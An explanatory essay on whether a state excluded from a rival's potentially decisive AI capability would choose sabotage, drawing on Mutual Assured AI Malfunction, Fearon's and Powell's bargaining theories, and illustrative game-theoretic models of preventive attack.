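# Would a State Destroy a Rival's AI Capability That It Cannot Obtain Itself?

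## What choice does the excluded state face?

States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons programme before it could produce a weapon. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers and later security scholars have produced a small body of writing on whether a state might do the same to a rival's artificial intelligence (AI). In the case they consider, one state, the leading state, is close to an AI capability that both governments believe could be decisive. The other, the excluded state, cannot build, buy, steal or share that capability in time to matter, but may still be able to wreck it.

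A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and to keep that position. A faster-growing economy or a better air force falls well short. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage, and experts dispute whether any AI could deliver one.

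### The options

A state that is behind can try to catch up by training its own models on its own chips. This takes a lot of money and, worse, a lot of time. The largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US economic output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Brookings, another think tank, reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years.

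The excluded state can also buy access, either by importing chips or by renting time on someone else's machines over the internet. Export controls make this harder but not impossible. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted chips from the US designer Nvidia have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Buying access also leaves the state dependent on the continued goodwill of a seller it fears.

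Stealing the capability is a cheaper option for the excluded state. Its spies may copy a finished model, or its engineers may train a new model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts think this is not the only explanation for those companies' progress.

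A state can also join an alliance and share the leader's AI capability. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so for most countries sharing means an arrangement with Washington. The leader's chief rival can hardly count on such an arrangement, but it can negotiate over the pace of development, a share of the benefits or guarantees about use. Observers watched for an agreement on pace when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, but *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) described expectations of any serious accord as low.

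The excluded state can accept the leader's advantage and adapt without giving up the competition. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. They would spy on the results and expect to put the technology to better use. An attack would only hinder this "fast follower" strategy.

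Finally, the excluded state can sabotage the AI capability it cannot obtain. Sabotage means any deliberate act, covert or open, digital or physical, that destroys or sets back a rival's AI capability. Examples range from a covert computer intrusion to a missile strike.

A state is truly excluded when catching up, buying, stealing and sharing have all failed or would come too late. It can still negotiate, accept the situation or sabotage the rival's capability. The question is when it would choose sabotage.

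### Players, payoffs and threats

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each decision-maker is called a player. Treating a state as a single player is a simplification, since a real government's ministries and armed forces often disagree. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including lives, wealth and survival. A state's payoffs can be compared with each other but not with its rival's, so a 5 for one state is not the same amount of good as a 5 for the other.

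States rarely know how an act will turn out, so they have to compare expected values. The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to steal a model has a 30 per cent chance of success, that success is worth 10 and that failure is worth 0. The attempt's expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. A state with these payoffs should prefer the attempt to a guaranteed payoff of 2 but not to one of 4.

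An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The table below uses invented payoffs for illustration. The leading state either presses on with its AI project or holds back, and the excluded state either waits or commits sabotage. The leading state's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Excluded state waits | Excluded state commits sabotage |
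|---|---|---|
| **Leading state holds back** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Leading state presses on** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each state must choose without seeing the other's choice. The leading state does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 rather than 5 if the rival waits, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival attacks. The excluded state can work this out, and if the leading state will press on, it prefers sabotage (2) to waiting (0). The only equilibrium is therefore a race that ends in an attack, and each state gets 2 when both could have had 5.

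Now suppose the leading state moves first and the excluded state sees its move. If the leading state presses on, sabotage is still the excluded state's better reply, and the leading state ends with 2. If it holds back, the excluded state prefers to wait, and each gets 5. The leading state therefore holds back. No attack takes place because the threat of sabotage is credible, meaning that the excluded state would have good reason to carry it out if the leading state pressed on. The threat would lose its credibility if fear of retaliation lowered the excluded state's payoff from sabotaging an advancing project from 2 to −1. The excluded state would then prefer to accept 0, and the leading state, knowing this, would press on. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for keeping the peace, relies on mutual threats of sabotage.

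Strategists also distinguish preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, from preemptive attacks, which a state launches because it believes the rival is about to strike. An attack on an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. The distinction would be less clear if a state believed that, within days of completing the project, its rival would have a disarming weapon and use it.

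### What an AI capability consists of

An attacker could target any of several parts of an AI capability. One is chips, the specialised processors used to train and run models. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the most advanced ones. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many chips a state has as well as how good its models are, because capable AI systems running on those chips could do the work of a skilled labour force.

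Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that these buildings need an uninterrupted supply of electricity to run and cool the hardware. The group's figures show that US data centres consumed 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones about 140. Power stations and transmission lines are therefore part of the capability too.

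The hardware produces model weights, which are the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts until the model works. The weights are stored in a file that is very expensive to make but costs little to copy. Algorithms are the methods for designing and training models. They exist in code, in papers and in the memories of the people who devised them. Those people are the last component, and they are scarce. Mueller's list of what a preventive attacker might target includes nearly the same components, plus chip factories and investors.

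### From *Superintelligence* to the policy debate

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build such a system would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the book for the point that states have gone to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain such a lead.

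In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the free world had to reach superintelligence first. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race would defeat its own purpose, partly because it could cause a war.

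*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025 and introduced MAIM, the best-known proposal in the debate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded within a month in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the changes the scheme would need. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the research organisation RAND wrote a working paper on the risk of preventive attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) included "Threat of Sabotage" among four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI, and rated its risk of war as high. The volume with Mueller's chapter on how to avert such attacks appeared in September 2025. In another essay in that volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, so a state has less reason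 to take extreme measures against a rival that develops it first.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds better AI.

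### The United States and China in late 2026

Most writers on the subject treat the United States as the leading state and China as the one at risk of exclusion. By most measures China trails by some months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Chinese models have followed seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. In November the analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

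The gap between US and Chinese models varies with the test, sometimes by a lot. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at one kind of web programming. Axios reported the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In a US and British assessment of cyberattack skill published a week later, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That estimate is rough because CAISI drew it from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

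Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller lag for two other Chinese models. According to its result, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), they perform about as well in cyber capability as closed models (those whose weights are not released) from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, measures the gap in performance instead and puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of half a year, because a few points on a benchmark may take months to gain. Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones, and a decisive system might well exist inside a laboratory before anyone outside could test it.

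The United States and China differ more in computing power than in model quality. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, according to Freedom Frequency.

China is therefore not an excluded state today. It builds models near the frontier, obtains some restricted chips and, if the US accusations are right, learns from American models as well. Whether its lag of six to nine months could exclude it depends on how fast a lead becomes a decisive advantage. If that took several years, China would reach the same capability in time. If AI systems began to improve their successors so quickly that a lead of a few months was decisive, the same lag would exclude China, and its shortage of chips would make it harder to recover. Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but no laboratory near the frontier, is already closer than China to being an excluded state.

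Chinese leaders would also have to see the race in these terms, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. American policy could still push China towards exclusion. Anthropic, a leading US laboratory, has urged tighter controls on computing power and action against distillation so that democracies can lock in a commanding lead by 2028. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) described US technology controls as poised between deals with China and strong enforcement, and considered a middle path more likely than either.

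## Why would the two states fail to strike a bargain?

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both governments know this in advance, some settlement should leave each of them better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats the central puzzle about war as why governments still fight when they understand what they will lose. Others adopted this framing, and widely used textbooks now explain war as a failure of bargaining, according to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025).

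Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40. If one state is stronger, the range of acceptable divisions shifts in its favour but does not disappear. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would insist on at least 70, and its rival would accept anything above 10.

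An excluded state's fear of the leading state's AI does not fully explain why it would attack. The leading state has a great deal to lose from an attack and could offer something to prevent it, so an explanation must also show why no offer would be enough.

### Fearon's three explanations

One explanation is private information. Each government knows more than the other about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and each has reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that Japan would not dare attack them. Japanese leaders knew better than the Russians how good the Japanese army was, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A would-be saboteur has the same difficulty, because proving that it can damage a rival's data centres would help the rival protect them. Poor information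 about the rival's AI can also cause attacks.

Better information does not always make a bargain easier to reach, though. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose government became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty about his aims had been the only obstacle, Britain would have conceded enough to satisfy him once it understood them.

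Some prizes are also hard to divide. Fearon mentions disputes over which prince should take a throne, and a decisive advantage in AI looks similar, since two rivals cannot both hold one. He doubts that indivisible goods explain many wars, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. War over an indivisible prize is like a lottery that does heavy damage to both players, and the two states could avoid the damage by holding an actual lottery with the same odds. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to hand over the prize, and no court would force it to.

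That leaves the commitment problem, in which both sides would benefit from a deal now but know that one of them would gain by breaking it later. Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first improves a state's odds by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that this temptation has often been strong enough to cause a war by itself.

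Fearon thinks commitment problems matter more when power is shifting. Work on preventive war describes a rising state and a declining one, which in the AI case are the leading state and the excluded state. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard against Austria in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there anyway. In Fearon's account the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen without malice or misinformation on either side. Fearon does not claim that this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders still hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war.

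*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of commitment problems.

### A ten-period example

These numbers are again invented. The leading state and the excluded state divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. The prize stands for everything they dispute, such as territory, trade and influence. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period. Fighting reduces the excluded state's payoff by 0.1. Its chance of winning is 0.5 in the first period and 0.1 from the second period on, when the leading state's AI is ready.

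If the excluded state fights immediately, it can expect 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9.

If the excluded state waits, the leading state can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. From the second period on, the leading state will concede only what the excluded state could get by fighting then, which is 9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 to the excluded state, less than it would get by fighting immediately, so it fights.

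An equal split in every period would give each state 5. If war also leaves the leading state 0.1 worse off, both would prefer this split to the 4.9 they can expect from fighting. But in the second period the leading state could break the agreement, concede a total of 0.8 over the nine remaining periods and keep 8.2 instead of the 4.5 it had agreed to. The excluded state can foresee this, so it has reason to reject the split.

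Now suppose that its chance of winning falls only to 0.45. A war in the second period would be worth 9 × 0.45 − 0.1 = 3.95. Peace is then worth up to 4.95, slightly more than war, and a deal holds. To find the break-even point, call the later chance of winning *q* and set the value of peace equal to the value of war:

1 + 9*q* − 0.1 = 4.9, so *q* = 4/9, or about 0.444.

A drop of less than six percentage points is therefore enough to cause a war. A higher cost of war would not necessarily prevent it. If the excluded state's cost of war were 1 instead of 0.1, the break-even point would stay at 0.444, because the extra cost would reduce the value of fighting now and the value of threatening to fight later by the same amount.

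### Why speed and size matter

The leading state can hand over at most 1 in any period. If the other state's value of fighting falls by more than that before the next round of bargaining, the leading state cannot make up the loss now, and its promises to do so later are not believable. In the example, the value of fighting falls from 4.9 to 0.8, a loss of 4.1.

The same decline does not prevent a bargain if it comes slowly enough. In the table, the excluded state's chance of winning still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but in five steps.

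| Period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Loss from waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.21 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The excluded state loses no more than 1 at any step, so the leading state can always give it enough immediately to make waiting worthwhile. To do so, the leading state has to give up 95 per cent of the prize in the first period. The excluded state ends up nearly powerless, but it has collected 4.5 by then.

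Fearon's own model has no last period. It uses a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now. Let the rising state's chance of winning go from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and let *c* be the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is one hundredth of the cost of war. A jump from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the left-hand side 0.31, so war follows unless it costs more than 31, which is over three times the value of holding the entire prize forever (10). A rise from 0.5 to 0.55 makes the left-hand side negative, so there is no war.

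Powell found that, in this case and several others, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total value available minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the ten-period example, the surplus is 10 − 4.9 − 4.9 = 0.2, while the value of war to the leading state rises by 3.1 in a single period, from 4.9 to 8.0. Powell's rule gives a break-even chance of 0.422 rather than 0.444 because it allows for a deal in which the excluded state gets the whole surplus, while the higher figure assumes that the leading state keeps it.

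The damage from war matters much more if it includes part of what the two states are fighting over. Powell works out the case in which war destroys a fraction *d* of everything they will ever divide. If they are very patient, the declining state is sure to attack when its rival's chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 0.25 for a war that destroys a fifth of the total, and 1 for a war that destroys half. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so on these assumptions a state that expected nuclear war to ruin at least half of what it cared about would never start one to stop a rival's rise. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, after working through three scenarios. They think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its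 own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI could give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities leapt ahead extremely rapidly or discontinuously, because other states would keep up with gradual progress. If this is right, the sudden leap that would make AI decisive is also the condition under which bargaining is most likely to fail.

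A large enough leap in AI capability would also weaken the usual ways of backing up a promise. The leading state can signal good intentions or put money at stake, but Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a sum that is enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

Powell describes another cause of war that does not require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival for ever but find the permanent expense worse than a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An excluded state that had to keep rebuilding its defences against a rival's AI could likewise come to prefer war to the continuing expense.

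### Could they bargain over the AI itself?

The example assumes that the leading state cannot control its rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that a rising state usually has some control. If growing too fast would provoke an attack, it can offer to grow more slowly. Suppose the leading state in the example limits its AI so that its rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.45. The leading state can then give its rival 4.9 in exchange for peace and keep 5.1, which is more than the 4.9 it would expect from war. Fearon had mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux proved that if states can trade military capabilities as freely as they trade territory, war never occurs in equilibrium, however fast the shift would otherwise have been.

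States have made such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community put French and German production of two materials essential to war under a common authority. Chadefaux suspects, plausibly, that many more cases leave no trace because states hold back before anyone has to negotiate, but this is hard to test.

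*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models states bargaining over territory that also makes its owner stronger. In the model, the weaker state makes a series of small concessions rather than fight, as long as each one shifts the military odds only slightly. If extra territory improves those odds steeply enough, the concessions continue until the weaker state has almost disappeared. War becomes possible when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

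Patell and Guest mention two ways to avoid a decisive advantage: deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities, and not building superintelligence. These amount to sharing AI capabilities and slowing their development, and each would have to meet some difficult conditions.

A slowdown would have to start while the excluded state could still act against a breach, and it would have to stop the leading state before any sudden jump in capability. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of a capability that cannot be adjusted in small steps. Chips can be limited in small steps, and inspectors could count them much as they once counted battleships. But nobody knows how many chips a decisive system would need, so a cap would require a wide safety margin. Better algorithms would shrink that margin over time, and engineers cannot hand over or forget what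 they know. Chadefaux thinks this sort of problem is less serious than it sounds, because knowledge usually needs material resources to have any military effect. For AI, that argument holds only as long as large quantities of chips remain necessary.

The excluded state would need to verify that the leading state was complying. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That seems optimistic, since the same kinds of chips can train a new model or serve paying customers. This dual use also means that a slowdown could reduce the leading state's income as well as its power. Chadefaux makes the same point about economic growth, which China might refuse to slow merely to reassure its neighbours.

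Sharing the capability is also difficult for other reasons. Access over the internet would depend on the leading state's promise not to withdraw it. Handing over the model's weights is harder to reverse, but the United States has many more chips than China and could run far more copies of the same model. A lasting balance would therefore have to cover chips and electricity too. If the leading state gave away too much, it would have to worry about whether its rival would keep its promises.

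A state that limits its AI to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against the others, and Chadefaux shows that this can make war the better choice even when both sides are fully informed. Domestic politics can also prevent a bargain. The Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt in 1930 after signing a naval agreement that many on the right saw as treason. Finally, the rising state may be too impatient to make large concessions now for later gains. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing could be a rising democracy with a declining autocracy, which is close to how many American writers picture the AI race. He also warns that a state's patience is hard to observe.

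### When the weaker side can destroy one asset

Most of these models treat an attack as a war that settles the whole dispute, but sabotage is more limited. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might expect to keep a limited attack on AI infrastructure from growing into a full war, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Powell's formula does not apply exactly, because destroying a data centre does not decide who gets the prize. Still, a state that would never accept the losses of a nuclear war might accept those of sabotage, and a smaller shift in power could be enough to provoke sabotage.

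Sabotage also gains the excluded state less than victory in war would. In the ten-period example, victory gives it the whole prize permanently. Successful sabotage only keeps its chance of winning a war from falling until the leading state rebuilds. The two governments then face the same bargaining problem again, unless the excluded state has used the time to catch up or negotiate.

The excluded state's ability to sabotage its rival's AI might make negotiation easier. The leading state has more reason to accept limits on its most advanced AI if it could lose it anyway, and both states would avoid some losses if there were no attack. But a deal would require new promises that either state could break. The excluded state could accept payment for leaving the data centres alone, then attack them a year later. The leading state could use that year to make them much harder to reach, and would then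 have less reason to keep paying.

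## When is sabotage better than waiting, and does being shut out matter?

If the two states cannot reach a lasting deal, the excluded state must either attack its rival's AI or wait and accept the risk. A short inequality, the sabotage condition, shows which option has the better expected result for that state. It also separates the effect of exclusion from other reasons to attack.

### The sabotage condition

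The calculation needs nine quantities. The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the rival gains a decisive capability and uses it against the state | 0.3 |
| *a* | Chance that the state gets an offsetting capability in time | 0 or 0.4 |
| *s* | Chance that sabotage prevents the loss | 0.5 |
| *V* | The state's loss if its rival uses a decisive capability against it | 100 |
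| *k* | Direct cost of sabotage | 4 |
| *r* | Chance that the rival destroys the state's own AI in return | 0.2 |
| *R* | The state's loss if that happens | 0 or 20 |
| *e* | Added chance of a major war | 0.1 |
| *W* | The state's loss in that war | 80 |

A state that waits suffers the loss *V* only if its rival gains and uses the capability and the state has nothing to offset it, so its expected loss is *q*(1 − *a*)*V*. The offset might be a comparable AI or something quite different, such as nuclear forces that the rival's AI could not find.

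Sabotage reduces this expected loss to *q*(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)*V*. It also adds the direct cost, the risk to the state's own AI and the risk of war, which come to *k* + *rR* + *eW*. Sabotage is better than waiting when the reduction is larger than the added cost:

*q*(1 − *a*)*sV* > *k* + *rR* + *eW*.

A state with no AI of its own (*R* = 0) and no prospect of an offset (*a* = 0) stands to gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 from sabotage and to lose 4 + 0.1 × 80 = 12, so it attacks. If it has a 40 per cent chance of an offset, the gain falls to 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 9 and the loss is still 12, so it waits. The break-even chance is only 20 per cent.

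The result also depends on how bad the state considers a major war compared with domination by its rival. With these numbers, it considers war somewhat less bad. If it put its loss from war at 110 instead of 80, the loss from sabotage would rise to 15 and cancel the gain.

Because the gain from sabotage is a product, it is small if *q*, 1 − *a* or *s* is close to zero, unless the feared loss is enormous. The costs are added together, so a single large one can rule out sabotage by itself. Before it attacks, a state therefore has to believe that the rival's AI will probably be decisive and hostile, that nothing else will offset it, that an attack would work, and that the attack would probably not start a major war.

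In a simpler version by Patell and Guest, the leading state currently intends restraint, but there is a chance *p* that it will be aggressive by the time it gains a decisive advantage. Its rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than the loss from conflict divided by the loss from domination. If those losses are 12 and 100, the threshold is 12 per cent. Their model assumes that a preventive attack always works. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles to 24 per cent, and adding a 40 per cent chance of an offset raises it to 40 per cent.

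If a government regards domination and nuclear war as equally final, *V* and *W* are the same size and the smaller costs hardly matter. The condition then reduces to *q*(1 − *a*)*s* > *e*, which means sabotage must remove more risk of catastrophe than it creates. With the values above, a state would accept up to 15 percentage points of added war risk if it had no prospect of an offset, and up to nine if it had a 40 per cent chance of one.

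### What the sum leaves out

The calculation compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait and attack later. Suppose, as an extreme case, that within a year the excluded state will know for certain whether its rival is going to gain a decisive capability and use it. There is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will. In that case, sabotage prevents a loss of 50 and causes a loss of 12, for a net gain of 38. Otherwise, the state does nothing. Waiting a year is therefore worth 0.3 × 38 = 11.4, while attacking now is worth only 3. Attacking now is better only if a hostile rival would have more than about a 74 per cent chance of gaining the capability within the year.

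*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) studies when a state that already has a new weapon would go to war to stop a rival from copying it. The case for war grows as the rival gets closer to succeeding. The state may therefore delay fighting until late and risk a surprise, such as the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The rival has good reason to hide its progress. An excluded state watching a laboratory abroad faces much the same trade-off, but it has never built the technology itself, so it will find it harder to tell how close the laboratory is.

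The sum also treats the probabilities as fixed, but the leading state can change them by protecting its data centres, threatening retaliation or offering guarantees, and probably will if it expects an attack. Some of the losses also overlap, since a state already ruined by war has less left for its rival to take. This makes little difference in the example, where the remaining risk of domination after sabotage contributes 15 to the sum and the chance of war is one in ten, so the overlap is at most 1.5.

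Expected values ignore attitudes to risk. A 30 per cent chance of losing 100 has the same expected value as a certain loss of 30, but leaders may not see the two as equivalent. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence"), uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

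### What exclusion changes

Being shut out affects two terms in the condition. A state with no route to the capability is less likely to have an offset, so *a* falls and the gain from sabotage rises. It also has less AI of its own for its rival to destroy, so *R* falls and the state loses less from sabotage. The table shows each effect, with a state's own AI valued at 20 if it has any.

| The state's position | Gain from sabotage | Cost of sabotage | Better choice |
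|---|---|---|---|
| No prospect of an offset, no AI to lose | 15 | 12 | Sabotage |
| No prospect of an offset, some AI to lose | 15 | 16 | Wait |
| 40 per cent chance of an offset, no AI to lose | 9 | 12 | Wait |
| 40 per cent chance of an offset, some AI to lose | 9 | 16 | Wait |

In this example, a state attacks only if it has no hope of parity and nothing at stake in AI. Exclusion changes the choice only when sabotage and waiting are otherwise close in value. If the feared loss were 300 instead of 100, the gain would be at least 27, so sabotage would be better in all four rows. If the added chance of war were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the state would wait in all four.

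Few states are completely shut out. Bas and Coe assume that once one state has a technology, others are at least as likely to obtain it as before, because they know it is possible and can spy on the state that has it. Patell and Guest add that a state might expect to gain a strategic advantage outside frontier AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the losers of the race may eventually catch up if the leader's advantage is not decisive.

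Even if the excluded state has no AI of its own, it is still vulnerable to other kinds of retaliation. The leading state could answer an attack on its data centres by striking power stations, ports or military bases. If the retaliation stops short of a major war, these losses belong in *k*, and they could easily exceed the value of any AI the excluded state has. Russia, for example, has little frontier AI but many other assets that could be attacked.

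Exclusion can also make sabotage less useful. Most attacks would only delay a project, so the benefit depends on what the attacker can do with the time. Suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of causing a long delay, and a state that is close behind has a 62.5 per cent chance of securing itself during that delay. Its *s* is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, as in the example. If a state with no chips and few engineers has only a 25 per cent chance of securing itself, its *s* is 0.2. With *a* = 0, this lowers the gain from 15 to 6, well below the cost of 12. The state could attack again whenever the rival rebuilt, but each attack would bring further costs and another risk of war. This is a serious weakness in the idea that desperation leads to sabotage, because the states with the least hope of catching up may also be the least able to use a delay.

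### Is the state in front more likely to attack?

Burdette and Demelash, whose RAND study treats the question most directly, do not single out exclusion as a variable. The study's four variables, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, all correspond to terms in the condition. The character of the expected shift in power largely determines *q*, *a* and *V*. The effectiveness of preventive strategies is *s*, and their costs make up the right-hand side. The fourth variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including conflict over excessive demands it might make once it is stronger. This affects the part of *q* that concerns whether the rival would use its advantage.

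According to the study, the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. An attack is less likely if AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark concludes that officials who learn how powerful AI might become will be more likely to consider an attack.

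The sabotage condition suggests why Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely overall, since it requires so many things to be true at once. If *q*, 1 − *a* and *s* were each 0.5, the gain would be an eighth of the feared loss, and the harm from a war between nuclear powers would probably exceed that gain. Others are less confident that war is unlikely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

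The leading state may be more dangerous than the one it has shut out, if the study is right that attacks to keep a monopoly on AGI are more likely than attacks to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, reports the same result.

Bas and Coe's model gives one possible explanation. Its set-up is like that of the ten-period example, but with no last period. Let *p* be the attacker's present chance of winning, *p*′ its chance once the rival has the new technology, *c* each side's cost of war per period, and λ the rival's chance of getting the technology in any one period. As before, δ is the discount factor. For the two cases compared here, their conditions for war reduce to the same form:

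*p* − *c* + λ(*p* − *p*′)δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + 2λ*c*δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose, again for illustration, that δ is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. A state with a monopoly on the technology has a 90 per cent chance of winning, which would fall to 50 per cent if its rival got the technology too. The condition for attacking is 0.8 + 3.6λ > 1 + 1.8λ, so this state attacks when λ is greater than 1/9. A state that can never get the technology, and whose rival does not have it yet, has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which would fall to 10 per cent if the rival got it. The condition becomes 0.4 + 3.6λ > 1 + 1.8λ, so this state attacks only when λ is greater than 1/3.

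Both states stand to lose 40 percentage points. The holder of the monopoly attacks at a much lower level of danger because it is more likely to win the war. The model leaves out the risk to the attacker's own AI, which would make a leading state more cautious. It also covers only all-out war. Bas and Coe think states would launch limited attacks for the same reasons but might have to repeat them.

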